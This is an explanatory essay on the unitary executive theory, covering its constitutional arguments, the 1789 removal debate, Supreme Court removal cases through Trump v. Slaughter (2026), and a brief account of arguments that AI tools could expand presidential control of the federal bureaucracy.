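# Unitary executive theory and AI-enabled presidential control of the bureaucracy

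## What the unitary executive theory claims, and how the executive branch is organised

Unitary executive theory holds that Article II of the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. Legal scholars call its defenders unitarians. The dispute over presidential control dates back to the First Congress in 1789. In June 2026 the Supreme Court adopted much of the theory in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which left the president free to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason or none. Even with that kind of authority, a president can have little say in what some two million employees do from day to day. A newer argument is that artificial intelligence could change this.

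### From the president down to the career staff

The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, used official records to count 2,035,344 civilian employees of the executive branch in January 2026, 12% fewer than in September 2024 (*The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*, 2026). The count excludes the Postal Service, foreign service officers, uniformed troops, contractors and much of the intelligence community, so many more people do the executive's work. Departures exceeded hires by about 264,000 in President Trump's first year back in office. The official running total on the *Workforce Changes* page of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, was a net loss of 258,108 in September 2026. The workforce therefore seems to have stopped shrinking, though that total lacks September data from some defence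 offices.

Nearly all of these people are career civil servants, hired on merit, who stay when the president changes. A president can make only roughly 4,000 political appointments, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits*, or about one for every 500 employees. About 1,200 of these posts need the Senate's consent. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve*, a guide for would-be appointees, lists agency heads, their top deputies, general counsels and US attorneys among them. Most of the other appointees are White House aides, senior managers just below the confirmed leaders, or holders of "Schedule C" posts, which range from junior assistants to chiefs of staff. On 31 July 2026, President Trump had 2,928 of these senior managers and Schedule C appointees in place, more than any administration in at least 40 years.

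Constitutional law also divides senior officials into principal and inferior officers. A principal officer, such as the head of an agency, needs Senate confirmation. An inferior officer works under a principal officer's supervision, and Congress may let the president alone, a department head or a court make the appointment. Most federal employees are neither kind of officer. The Supreme Court has treated the president's power over the two kinds differently, and in *Slaughter* it did not say whether the president may directly dismiss an inferior officer whom an agency head appointed.

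A single secretary runs each of the large departments, and the president may dismiss that secretary at will. Congress has put other agencies under boards or commissions whose members have for-cause protection, which means the president may remove them only for stated reasons. The usual reasons are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a formula the Congressional Research Service quotes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Lawyers call these bodies independent agencies, and there are dozens of them. After *Slaughter*, most of their protections look unlikely to survive, although the Court upheld those of the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day.

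The president also has his own staff, the Executive Office of the President. It includes the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews draft rules before agencies publish them.

### Congress designs the offices

Congress, not the president, creates this structure. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, calls the legislature the "primary architect" of executive agencies. Congress passes a statute that creates an office, lists what its holder may and must do, and provides the money. The statute usually gives the power to a named official, for example by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to issue a rule or the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard.

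Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor and one of the best-known unitarians, describes the powers that the theory leaves to Congress in *Fragmented Features of the Constitution's Unitary Executive* (2009). He compares the president with the eighteenth-century British Crown. The king could create offices, decide their duties and pay the holders out of the civil list, an annuity that Parliament typically fixed at the start of a reign. The president has no constitutional right to do any of this. He cannot merge the Defense and State departments under one secretary or give the Environmental Protection Agency a veto over the Defense Department's rules. In 1789 Congress let the president decide what the Secretaries of War and Foreign Affairs would do, but it specified the Secretary of the Treasury's functions itself. For the government's first eight decades, the Attorney General had no statutory authority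 over the district attorneys who prosecuted federal cases, and no president gave him authority over them. Prakash concludes that federal officers answer both to Congress, which sets the purpose and budget of their offices, and to the president, who directs their work.

Everyone agrees that Congress may give a power to the Secretary of Transportation, but people disagree about whether Congress, by naming the Secretary, can stop the president from deciding how the Secretary uses it.

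### The two clauses

Article II opens with the Vesting Clause: "The executive Power shall be vested in a President". This gives one person the power to carry out the law, though the framers could have given it to a council. Supporters of unitary executive theory read "*the* executive Power" to mean all of that power, and "*a* President" to mean that nobody else holds any of it except on the president's behalf.

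Article II also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The Take Care Clause presupposes that other people will do most of the executing, and it makes the president responsible for whether they do it faithfully. Supporters of the theory argue that the president must therefore be able to command them.

Neither clause mentions dismissal. Impeachment is the only way of removing an executive officer that the Constitution mentions, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *The President's Removal Power*, so both sides have had to rely on history and the Constitution's structure.

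### Removing, directing and taking over

Suppose a statute tells the Secretary of Transportation to issue a safety rule for trucks, and the president wants a weaker rule than the Secretary does. A supporter of the unitary executive theory may claim up to three powers for the president.

The president may **remove** the Secretary and nominate someone more willing. He may **direct** the Secretary to issue the weaker rule, a power lawyers call directive authority. Or he may **take over the decision** and issue the rule himself, even though the statute names the Secretary. Prakash counts all three as parts of the theory.

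Harrison (2023), who thinks the theory is correct, says it is a mistake to equate it with the removal power, which is what the press and the courts mostly discuss. The truck rule shows why the distinction matters. If the president has only the power to remove, a Secretary can sign the strict rule and be fired, but the rule will still bind the industry until a successor goes through the process of changing it. If the president can direct the Secretary, the Secretary has no right to sign the rule against the president's instructions. If the president can take over the decision, the Secretary's opinion hardly matters.

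Some unitarians claim a power between directing and taking over, in which the president may veto or approve a subordinate's decision before it takes effect. *The President's Approval Power* (Chabot, 2023) describes this claim and disputes it using the First Congress's statutes. The claim that a president may take over decisions also has support outside academia. George W. Bush asserted in office that a president may supplant the discretion Congress gave to officers below him and use it directly, according to *The Unilateral Presidency* (2008).

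### Strong and weak versions

Unitarians and their critics also disagree about how far Congress may restrict these powers. In *The Unitary Executive*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2021) distinguish a strongly unitary presidency from a weakly unitary one by the president's power to remove officials. On the strong view, the president must have unrestricted power to remove the high-level officials who implement federal law. On the weak view, Congress may restrict that power under the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets it pass laws to put the government's powers into effect. The restriction must not stop the president from carrying out his constitutional functions.

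The same distinction applies to the other two powers. Prakash writes that many unitarians regard all three as "absolute", so that Congress can neither authorise an officer to disobey the president nor forbid the president to dismiss one. *The DIY Unitary Executive* (2021) describes an opposing camp, which thinks that Congress can in many contexts give officials discretion free from strict presidential control. Most people who hold that second view would not call themselves unitarians, and in ordinary legal usage the word means a defender of the strong version.

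A person could also mix the two views, holding that Congress may never restrict removal but may forbid the president to sign the truck rule himself. So a court can accept the strong view of removal without accepting it for directing or taking over.

Even under the strong version of the theory, Congress still creates the offices, sets their duties and controls their budgets, and the Senate still confirms principal officers. Prakash, who accepts the theory, argued in 2009 that the White House's procedures for reviewing agency rules had become "too 'unitary'", because no president has a constitutional right to put OIRA in charge of another department's regulations.

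### A different claim under the same name

Since the early 2000s, people have also used "unitary executive" to mean that the president has wide powers against Congress, the courts or citizens, including a power to depart from statutes in wartime. The two ideas are separate, and Samuel Alito explained the difference at the 2006 hearings on his nomination to the Supreme Court. Harrison (2017) recounts in *The Unitary Executive and the Scope of Executive Power* that senators asked whether Alito's support for the theory meant support for a president who could disregard legal limits. Alito pointed to the witness table and said that its size represented the scope of executive power, whereas the unitary executive concerned who within the executive branch controls whatever is on the table.

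Alito's later votes fit the distinction. He joined opinions that rejected claims of presidential power over state courts, the wording of official documents about Jerusalem, and appointments during Senate recesses, but he still insisted that the president controls the power the executive does have.

Not everyone clearly separates the scope of executive power from the question of who controls it. The National Constitution Center's *Interpretation & Debate* gives the name "Unitary Executive position" to a reading of the Vesting Clause under which "executive power" includes foreign policy and waging war, which is a claim about scope. A legal blog post, Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), finds it inexplicable that Prakash defends unitary control while warning, in book after book, about the growth of presidential power. Prakash sees no inconsistency, and as a matter of logic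 he is right, since a president could have complete control of a weak executive branch. But the more power Congress has given agencies, the more a president gains by controlling them, so anyone who worries about the scope of executive power has some reason to care who controls it.

### Legal authority, practical control and AI

Everything so far concerns legal authority, meaning what the president may lawfully order. Practical control is the extent to which officials do what the president wants. A president can have practical control without legal authority, as when the head of an independent agency follows his wishes without any duty to do so. More often, a president fails to get what he could lawfully demand.

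Prakash gives the example of a president who thinks the head of the Environmental Protection Agency is too lax and has every right to dismiss her. If a majority of the Senate wants lax enforcement, the only successor it will confirm may be even laxer, so the president may do better to keep her. More commonly, the president has no view on the matter at all. For *The Diffuse Executive*, Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023) interviewed 39 current and former officials from eleven agencies. The officials often knew something of the president's broad values but rarely knew what he wanted on a specific question, and they thought that on many questions he probably wanted nothing in particular.

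*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a published lecture by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, makes a compact three-step argument that AI could close this gap.

1. The law grants control. Under the strong theory, much of which the Supreme Court has now accepted, the president may control the officials who carry out federal law.
2. Practical limits have kept presidents from using most of that authority. A president has time to form opinions on a few dozen subjects at most, cannot know what millions of employees are doing, and depends on subordinates who may misunderstand an order, delay it or quietly resist it.
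3. AI may lift those limits. An AI system trained on the president's speeches and orders could predict what the president would want on questions he has never considered, and agencies could check their decisions against it (a preference model). Another could gather information from across the agencies and advise the president directly (an advisory model). AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could do some of the work that now passes through officials' hands.

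## The constitutional arguments for and against

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Constitution entitles the president to dismiss members of an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority and Justice Sonia Sotomayor for the dissenters, who drew the opposite conclusion from the same text and history. Because no clause expressly gives the president a power of dismissal, both justices argued from the meaning of "executive Power", the choice of a single president, a 1789 debate in the House of Representatives, a few small boards of the 1790s, and the claim that voters need one person to blame.

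### Does "executive Power" include dismissal?

One argument for the unitary executive begins with the British king, who could appoint and dismiss officers. The framers withheld some royal powers from the president, for example by letting Congress declare war and giving the Senate a vote on appointments. They wrote nothing about dismissal, so on this view the president has that power, along with any other executive power that the Constitution did not give to someone else. Wurman (2020) calls this the residual theory and says it prevails among formalists, who want sharp lines between the branches.

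Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash made an early case for presidential control in the modern debate with *The President's Power to Execute the Laws* (1994). They treated William Blackstone's view of executive power, from his standard account of English law, the *Commentaries*, as orthodox among the framers. *The Executive Power of Removal* (Bamzai and Prakash 2023) added material from the founding and the first administrations. It argues that "executive power" included authority to dismiss executive officials, and that early presidents acted on it by issuing commissions "during pleasure" and removing officers at will. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1780 that the power to appoint and remove executive officers was inherent in the executive. Even Luther Martin of Maryland, an opponent of the Constitution, warned that the president's appointees would depend on his "will and pleasure".

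Julian Davis Mortenson disputes the premise in *Article II Vests Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* (2019). The royal prerogative was the king's whole collection of powers. Mortenson argues that executive power was only one of them, the power to carry out the law, and that it could be used only when there was a law to carry out. Similarly, James Wilson, who pressed for a single president at the Constitutional Convention, told the delegates that the British model did not govern him and that the only powers he thought strictly executive were executing the laws and appointing officers.

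The king's power to dismiss officials was also patchy. The Congressional Research Service notes that Blackstone's long list of royal prerogatives does not include a general power of dismissal. The king could dismiss sheriffs at will, but coroners served for life unless he had one of several stated causes to remove them. From 1701 Parliament protected judges, whom Blackstone counted among the king's officers. The legal historian Jed Shugerman has found that the Crown could not dismiss many high officeholders, including some department heads. Jane Manners and Lev Menand collected more English and early American limits on removal in *The Three Permissions* (2021).

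Bamzai and Prakash answer that the framers drew a general idea of executive power from the practice of many governments, so British exceptions matter less than the idea. But they concede that Parliament could override the default rule that officers served at the king's pleasure, as Justice Sotomayor pointed out. If a legislature could protect an officer from the king, then a president who inherited the king's power inherited a power that a legislature could limit. Unitary executive theorists must therefore also argue that Congress lacks the authority Parliament had. Bamzai and Prakash defend that claim in *How to Think About the Removal Power* (2024) through their reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause.

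Another unitarian argument does not rely on the king's powers. In a brief in *Slaughter*, Wurman (2025) argues that executive power means at least the power to see that other people carry out the law. The president must choose those people, so the power to execute implies the power to appoint, which in turn implies the power to remove. Roberts relied on the same link between appointing and removing. Sotomayor thought the link hurt his case because the president cannot appoint a principal officer alone. Congress must first create the office, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. She found it strange to infer an unlimited power to remove from such a limited power to appoint.

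Caleb Nelson (2025), in *Must Administrative Officers Serve at the President's Pleasure?*, concluded that the Constitution's original meaning does not require that the president be able to remove officials at will. His view carries particular weight because he is a former clerk to Justice Clarence Thomas and an originalist, someone who thinks courts should follow that original meaning. The law professor William Baude called the essay a "bombshell", according to Ernst (2025), in *Liptak on Nelson's Originalist Defense of Humphrey's Executor*. Nelson argues from the text that carrying out the law is itself subject to law, so officials may use only the resources the law provides, in the ways it allows. On his reading, Congress could give the president a power of dismissal, and he would be executing the law when he used it, but the definition of "executive Power" does not require Congress to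 do so.

The Take Care Clause supports the unitary theory less than its proponents suppose. At the Convention, Madison proposed giving the executive a power "to carry into effect the national laws", but the committee that drafted the text replaced this power with a duty. According to the Congressional Research Service, Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein infer from this change that the framers gave the president the duty and left Congress to choose the means. Senator John C. Calhoun argued similarly in 1835 that if dismissal is a power needed to carry out another power, the Necessary and Proper Clause puts it under Congress's control. Nelson adds that a duty does not bring with it every power that would help fulfill it; nobody thinks, for example, that the clause lets the president imprison officials who disobey him.

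The argument based on the king's power is weak because statutes could override that power. Wurman's argument is better, but it depends on what a president needs in order to do the job, and the Constitution's text alone cannot settle that.

### One president and his deputies

Most states in 1787 had governors who could act only with a council's consent. At the Convention, Edmund Randolph called a single executive the "foetus of monarchy". James Wilson replied that a single executive was the best safeguard against monarchy, because one person could be held responsible. On 4 June the delegates chose a single president by seven states to three.

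Alexander Hamilton defended the choice of a single president in the *Federalist*, the essays that he, Madison and John Jay wrote to win ratification. In No. 70 he argued that when several people share executive power, they can hide their faults and blame one another. In No. 72 he called the people who run the departments the president's "assistants or deputies" and said they should be subject to his supervision. Chief Justice Roberts built on these arguments. In this view, an assistant who can use the president's power against his wishes and keep the job shares a power that the Convention had refused to divide.

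Sotomayor replied that choosing a single president over a council does not settle how far Congress may limit dismissals. Her strongest evidence came from Hamilton, who wrote in *Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent "would be necessary to displace as well as to appoint". He presented this as an advantage because a new president could not dismiss the whole government. Madison wrote in No. 39 that the tenure of "ministerial offices" would generally be regulated by law.

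Roberts thought neither the Madison passage nor the Hamilton passage supported Kagan's argument. Madison probably meant only that Congress could set fixed terms, and scholars still debate whether Hamilton's "displace" meant "remove" or "replace". In any case, by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the executive power.

Sotomayor has the better reading of Hamilton. Representative William Loughton Smith quoted No. 77 in the House in 1789 to show that the Senate must consent to removals. Smith wrote in a letter that Hamilton sent word the next day that he had changed his mind, and remarked that Hamilton was a candidate for the Treasury. If Smith had misread No. 77, Hamilton would more likely have said so. Still, Hamilton soon gave the view up, so No. 77 shows only that an advocate of a single president could once accept limits on dismissal. Madison's sentence is too short to prove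 much for either side.

Article II also says that the president may "require the Opinion, in writing" of each department's principal officer. Nelson asks why the framers would specify this small power of command if the Vesting Clause already gave the president command over everything. The law professor Akhil Amar, in an article on the clause from which Roberts quoted, reads the Convention differently, as rejecting a committee-style executive in favour of a president who stands over his department heads.

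Harrison (2023) argues in *The Unitary Executive Without Inherent Presidential Removal Power* that the Constitution puts the president in control of executive activity, including the policy choices that statutes leave to officials, but does not give him any particular tool of control, such as the power to dismiss officials at will. On this view, Congress may choose the tools as long as they are adequate. For example, if Congress protected the Secretary of Transportation from dismissal except for neglect of duty, and defined neglect to include disobeying a lawful instruction, the president would still control the department's truck rule. It is unclear whether the usual wording of for-cause protection works this way, because the Supreme Court has never defined its terms.

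The argument from structure is the best one for unitary executive theory. It gives good reason to think the president must have some effective means of control. But it justifies removal at will only if nothing less would be effective, and Roberts mostly asserted this rather than proving it. He also worried that without a firm rule, Congress could put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had not done this in the roughly ninety years that the Court's earlier rule had stood.

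### What the House decided in 1789

The First Congress had to create the executive departments, and in June 1789 the House took up a bill for a Department of Foreign Affairs. The bill made its secretary "removable by the President". Members disagreed about whether those words belonged there, and historians sort them into four loose camps:

- The presidential camp held that Article II already gave the president the power to remove.
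- The congressional camp held that Congress could decide who might remove an officer and on what terms.
- The senatorial camp held that the Senate, having confirmed an officer, must also consent to the removal.
- The impeachment camp held that impeachment was the only way.

Some people, including Madison, changed sides. He first told the House that Congress could decide whether an officer served at pleasure or during good behaviour. Later, after what he called a strict examination of the Constitution, he concluded that the legislature could not control removal.

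The presidential and congressional camps together won an early vote for the express words, by 33 or 34 to 20. Days later Madison and his ally Egbert Benson changed tactics. They feared that the words would look like a grant of power from Congress, when they believed the president already had the power. In three votes, the House added a clause about who would keep the department's papers "whenever the said principal officer shall be removed from office by the President", deleted the express words, and passed the amended bill. The Senate split ten to ten, and Vice President John Adams broke the tie in the bill's favour.

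Chief Justice Roberts read these votes as a victory for the presidential camp. Benson had said openly that the new wording was meant to "establish a legislative construction of the Constitution". Congress did the same for the Departments of War and the Treasury. Madison wrote to Jefferson that Congress had placed the removal power in the president as the reading that best fit the text. Even Richard Bland Lee, who had argued in the House that removal was up to Congress, wrote afterwards that the president's power had been recognised. The episode soon became known as the Decision of 1789.

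Critics consider members' reasons as well as their votes. A member of the congressional camp could support the clause about the papers because he was content for this secretary to be removable, and then oppose deleting the express words. A member of the senatorial camp could vote to delete those words because he thought them wrong. Each motion could therefore pass without a majority agreeing on the reason. Nelson concludes that no majority emerged for the view that the Constitution itself gave the president the power to remove officers at will, or for the view that Congress could decide.

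In *The Indecisions of 1789*, Shugerman (2023) argues that the vagueness was deliberate. The First Congress often used preambles and explanatory clauses to say what it meant, but Madison made the wording less explicit. His opponents called the change a retreat, while he and his allies presented it as a victory. Shugerman thinks modern unitarians have relied more on Madison's letters than on the debates.

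Even if a majority of the House believed that the Constitution let the president remove the secretary without the Senate, it would not follow that Congress could never require a good reason for removal, as the Court needed to show. No version of the bill raised that question. Prakash wrote in 2006 that the First Congress had not adopted the theory that legislation could never alter the president's removal power. Justice Sotomayor quoted him, while Roberts cited his later work with Bamzai.

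Roberts answered that the two questions are "one and the same". If removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict the power to pardon. Madison had said as much, and Chief Justice John Marshall later wrote that the decision treated the power as fixed in the Constitution. Roberts's reply is logical but rests on two assumptions. The first, which critics deny, is that a majority voted as it did because it accepted the presidential camp's theory. The second is that the Constitution cannot create a default, a power that the president has until Congress regulates it. Some early officials saw the removal power this way. In 1818 Attorney General William Wirt advised President Monroe that he could remove an officer because Congress said so explicitly when it wanted a more permanent tenure.

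Roberts and Sotomayor also both relied on Joseph Story, the Supreme Court justice who wrote a famous commentary on the Constitution in 1833. Story wrote in a footnote that the First Congress's vote "seems to have expressed" the view that Congress could not abridge the president's power. Roberts read this literally. Sotomayor read it alongside Story's main text, which described the vote as approving removal without the Senate's cooperation, and argued that Story meant only that Congress could not give the Senate a role in removals. Roberts's reading of the footnote is more natural, though Story doubted that the First Congress had been right.

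The debate of 1789 supports a president's power to dismiss a cabinet secretary without the Senate's consent, at least where no statute says otherwise. It does not show that Congress may never protect an officer from dismissal at will.

### Boards and officials of the 1790s

Critics also cite two bodies that early Congresses created. The Sinking Fund Commission was created in 1790 to help stabilise the national debt. Its five members were three cabinet secretaries, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Justice Sotomayor called it "at least semi-independent" because the president could not dismiss the Vice President or the Chief Justice. The Mint Board, created in 1792, also put the Chief Justice alongside officials whom the president could dismiss.

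Roberts replied that the president could have removed the Vice President and the Chief Justice from the commission, though not from their main jobs. Sotomayor found no evidence that any president had tried, and noted that he could not have filled the empty seats, since he cannot appoint anyone to either office on his own. Roberts's answer is speculative, but his argument does not depend on it. Most of the members were cabinet secretaries whom the president could remove at will, so neither body resembles a commission on which every member has for-cause protection. The two bodies do show that the founding generation let people outside the president's full control take part in executive work.

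Another commission of 1790 is closer to a modern one. Its three commissioners settled the war debts between the states and the federal government, and their decisions were final. Hamilton called them "distinct and Independant Officers". Roberts pointed out that Hamilton meant independent of the Treasury, and that nothing in the statute limited removal. But the statute gave the commissioners a fixed term, and Manners and Menand argue that people at the time understood a fixed term to rule out earlier dismissal. Their reading is supported by an 1820 law that gave a large group of officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, a proviso that would have been unnecessary if officials with fixed terms were already removable.

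Marshall also wrote in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that the president could not remove a justice of the peace with a five-year term. Roberts distinguished the case because such justices used the judicial power of the District of Columbia rather than the president's power, although Marshall's reasoning did not depend on that.

The most revealing example is the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled claims and accounts. Madison told the House in 1789 that there might be strong reasons why an officer with such judicial duties should not serve at the president's pleasure. Sotomayor relied on that remark, while Roberts relied on Madison's subsequent proposal that the Comptroller serve a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Roberts is right about removal, since Madison's plan would have left the president free to dismiss the Comptroller. But the word "unless" also suggests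 that a term of years without that clause might have protected an officer from removal, as Manners and Menand maintain.

The Comptroller raises a harder problem for directive authority. In 1808 President Jefferson wrote that he had no right to interfere with the Comptroller's work, and that the Comptroller would no more take direction from him than a Supreme Court justice would. Jefferson also thought the removal power was inherent in the executive, so at least one early president could believe in a broad power to remove officials without believing that he could tell every official how to decide.

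The practice of early presidents is better evidence for the majority. Presidents from Washington onwards claimed the power to remove officials, and Andrew Jackson used it on hundreds of them. Explicit limits on this power were rare before the Civil War. Sotomayor replied that Congress does not lose a power by leaving it unused. From 1887, Congress limited the president's power to remove the members of one commission after another, and more than a dozen presidents accepted this.

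The two sides disagree about whose practice counts. Roberts borrowed Madison's idea that regular practice can settle the meaning of an unclear text. He held that early practice had done so and that later Congresses could not undo it by passing statutes. His argument holds only if early practice settled whether Congress may limit removal, which early Congresses had mostly left untested. Nelson grants that many people after 1789 assumed the First Congress had settled the matter, but he thinks they were mistaken and that Congress had stopped following the supposed decision by the 1860s.

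### Whom voters can blame

Supporters of the unitary executive theory also argue that it makes officials democratically accountable. Voters choose the president, and he can answer to them for his officials only if he can dismiss those officials. Madison described a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers to the president and from the president to the community. If an independent commission makes a bad rule, the president can say that he had no power to stop it, an excuse he would lose if he could dismiss the commissioners at will.

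Justice Sotomayor agreed that accountability matters but denied that it is the only value in the Constitution. Hamilton had praised stability in *Federalist* No. 77, and Story feared that an unlimited removal power would turn officials into the president's "mere tools and creatures". She also doubted that commissions escape presidential influence. The president often chooses the chair and influences the budget, and the Federal Trade Commission's priorities shifted from one administration to the next while its members were still protected from removal.

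The interviews by Bernstein and Rodríguez raise another problem for the argument that elections hold the president accountable for agency decisions. Policies often began with career staff, a lawsuit, a member of Congress or the businesses an agency regulated, and political appointees often pursued projects of their own. The main exception was the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, whose rules the White House supervised closely. Even there, officials described White House staff managing the schedule and testing whether each choice would survive in court, but did not describe orders to adopt particular policies. If the president had no view on many decisions, a vote for or against him is weak evidence of what voters think of those decisions. Bernstein and Rodríguez also ask how an election can punish a president in a second term.

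Supporters of the unitary executive theory can reply that an employer is responsible for staff even when they act without instructions, which is a reason to let the employer dismiss them. That is fair, and 39 interviews cannot show who has legal authority over whom. But the interviews weaken the factual claim that letting a president dismiss officials at will lets voters judge what agencies do. Bernstein and Rodríguez think spreading decisions among many people serves accountability better, because agencies have to respond to one another and to the people their rules affect.

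In *The Death of Administrative Law*, Froomkin (2023) proposes a different kind of accountability. Congress gives agencies discretion but requires them to explain how they used it, based on the considerations Congress made relevant, and independent courts review the explanation. Froomkin reads Article II as creating a deliberative executive rather than a managerial one, which allows Congress to use procedure to guide how officials decide. On this view, an agency could hardly defend the weaker truck rule by saying only that the president wanted it. The argument applies more to the president's power to direct officials than to the power to dismiss them, because Congress can demand reasons even from an official the president can fire at will.

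Lessig and Sunstein read the Take Care Clause as favouring Congress, and in *The President and the Administration* (1994) they argued that the founders did not write strong presidential control over all administration into the Constitution. But Congress has since given agencies broad power to make policy, on a scale the founders did not foresee. Lessig and Sunstein concluded that strong presidential control of that policymaking now better serves the founders' commitment to accountable government.

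The accountability argument is stronger in this form because it does not depend on what the House meant in 1789. But it then rests on how government works today, which Congress can reasonably claim to judge for itself. Nelson draws the opposite conclusion from the same growth in agency power. He writes that if nearly everything the federal government does each day counts as executive, full presidential control gives one person more power than any sensible person should want anyone to have.

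## The Supreme Court on removing agency heads, from Myers to Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court first struck down a limit on presidential removals in 1926. In 1935 it upheld a different limit because of the kind of work the agency did, and for the next ninety years judges had to decide which of the two rulings governed each new kind of office. By 2026 the answer depended on whether an agency used any executive power, as almost every regulator does.

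### A postmaster and a commissioner

President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without consulting the Senate. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent to appoint or remove a postmaster, so Myers sued for back pay. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that no president can execute the laws alone, and that the president must therefore be able to choose the people who act for him and to remove those for whom he "can not continue to be responsible".

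Taft's reasoning went well beyond what the dispute required. Congress had given the Senate a say in dismissing postmasters, but it had not given postmasters the for-cause protection it gave members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Myers* could therefore be read narrowly, as barring Congress from taking part in removals, or broadly, as allowing the president to remove executive officers at will. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Sotomayor were still arguing over which reading was correct.

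The Court soon chose the narrow rule. William Humphrey, a Herbert Hoover appointee to the FTC, was an outspoken conservative who had called the agency a publicity bureau for socialist propaganda. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and asked him to resign. When Humphrey refused, Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter, two years into a seven-year term, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

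In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. Justice George Sutherland kept the president's unlimited power to remove "purely executive officers" such as postmasters. But he considered the FTC's work quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial, because the agency wrote reports for Congress, recommended antitrust remedies to courts, and filled in the meaning of "unfair methods of competition". Members of such an agency might perform executive functions, he wrote, but they used no part of the executive power, so Congress could protect them from removal. He left it to later cases to decide whether Congress could also protect officers who fell somewhere between a postmaster and a commissioner.

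In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Court extended removal protection to an official whose statute did not mention removal. Congress had created the War Claims Commission to decide claims by prisoners of war and interned civilians after the Second World War. President Eisenhower dismissed Myron Wiener, a Truman appointee, because he wanted members of his own choosing. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for a Court that was again unanimous, inferred from the commission's judicial work that Congress could not have meant its members to serve under threat of dismissal. After *Wiener*, courts could consider a body's function in deciding whether Congress had protected its members from removal, as well as whether Congress had the power to protect them.

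### How the test changed

Two cases about other subjects began to undermine Sutherland's categories. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), mainly a campaign-finance case, the Court described suing to enforce the law as the president's responsibility. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which concerned Congress's attempts to veto executive decisions, it said that an agency making rules under a statute uses executive power, even if the result looks like legislation. These cases made it harder to argue that an agency was doing something other than executing the law when it wrote rules and brought cases.

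*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned Congress's power to remove an officer. A deficit-reduction law let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, determine spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution. The Court held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who executes the laws, which restated the narrow rule of *Myers*. It left for-cause protection alone because the president still does the removing under that arrangement. But the Court also wrote that interpreting a statute in order to carry it out is "the very essence of 'execution' of the law". This fairly describes the FTC's ordinary work, and Roberts quoted it forty years later.

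The Court openly abandoned the old categories in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988). After Watergate, Congress had provided for independent counsels, special prosecutors whom a panel of judges appointed to investigate senior officials. Only the Attorney General could dismiss one, and only for good cause. Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, challenged the statute when an independent counsel, Alexia Morrison, was investigating him. Prosecution was clearly not quasi-judicial, and Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for seven justices, accepted that it was executive. He added that the powers the FTC held in 1935 would now also count as executive "at least to some degree".

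This removed the stated basis for *Humphrey's Executor*, but Rehnquist replaced it with a test of whether a limit on removal interferes with the president's ability to do his constitutional job. He thought this limit did not, since the counsel had one narrow task and the Attorney General could still dismiss her for misconduct. Because Morrison was an inferior officer, lawyers could dispute whether the test also covered the heads of agencies.

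Justice Antonin Scalia was the only dissenter. He thought a court should ask only whether prosecution was a purely executive power and whether the statute deprived the president of exclusive control over it. The majority had more or less conceded both points. Scalia thought this decided the case, because the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power and leaves judges no room to decide how much of it he can do without. Though he believed in a unitary executive, he also complained that Rehnquist had swept *Humphrey's Executor* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". Sutherland's opinion in that case had at least confined protection from removal to officers who supposedly used no executive power, whereas Rehnquist's test allowed Congress to protect a prosecutor.

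From 2010, the Court moved toward Scalia's approach, although it did not at first apply it to ordinary commissions. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that supervises the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members only for cause, and the parties assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. The president could not remove board members himself, and could not remove commissioners merely for disagreeing with him about whether a board member should stay. The Court struck down the board members' protection but left the board running and the SEC's assumed protection intact.

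*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) began when a law firm resisted the bureau's demand for documents. Congress had created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and put it under a single director with a five-year term and for-cause protection. Roberts, again with five votes, now described removal at will as the general rule, with two exceptions, one for inferior officers with limited duties and one for expert boards that, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, "do not wield substantial executive power". A powerful director acting alone fitted neither exception. Roberts also wrote that Sutherland's view of the FTC had "not withstood the test of time".

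Even so, in a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember agency. Sotomayor quoted this suggestion against him in *Slaughter*. If a board with all of the bureau's powers would have been lawful in 2020, the amount of executive power could not have been the whole problem.

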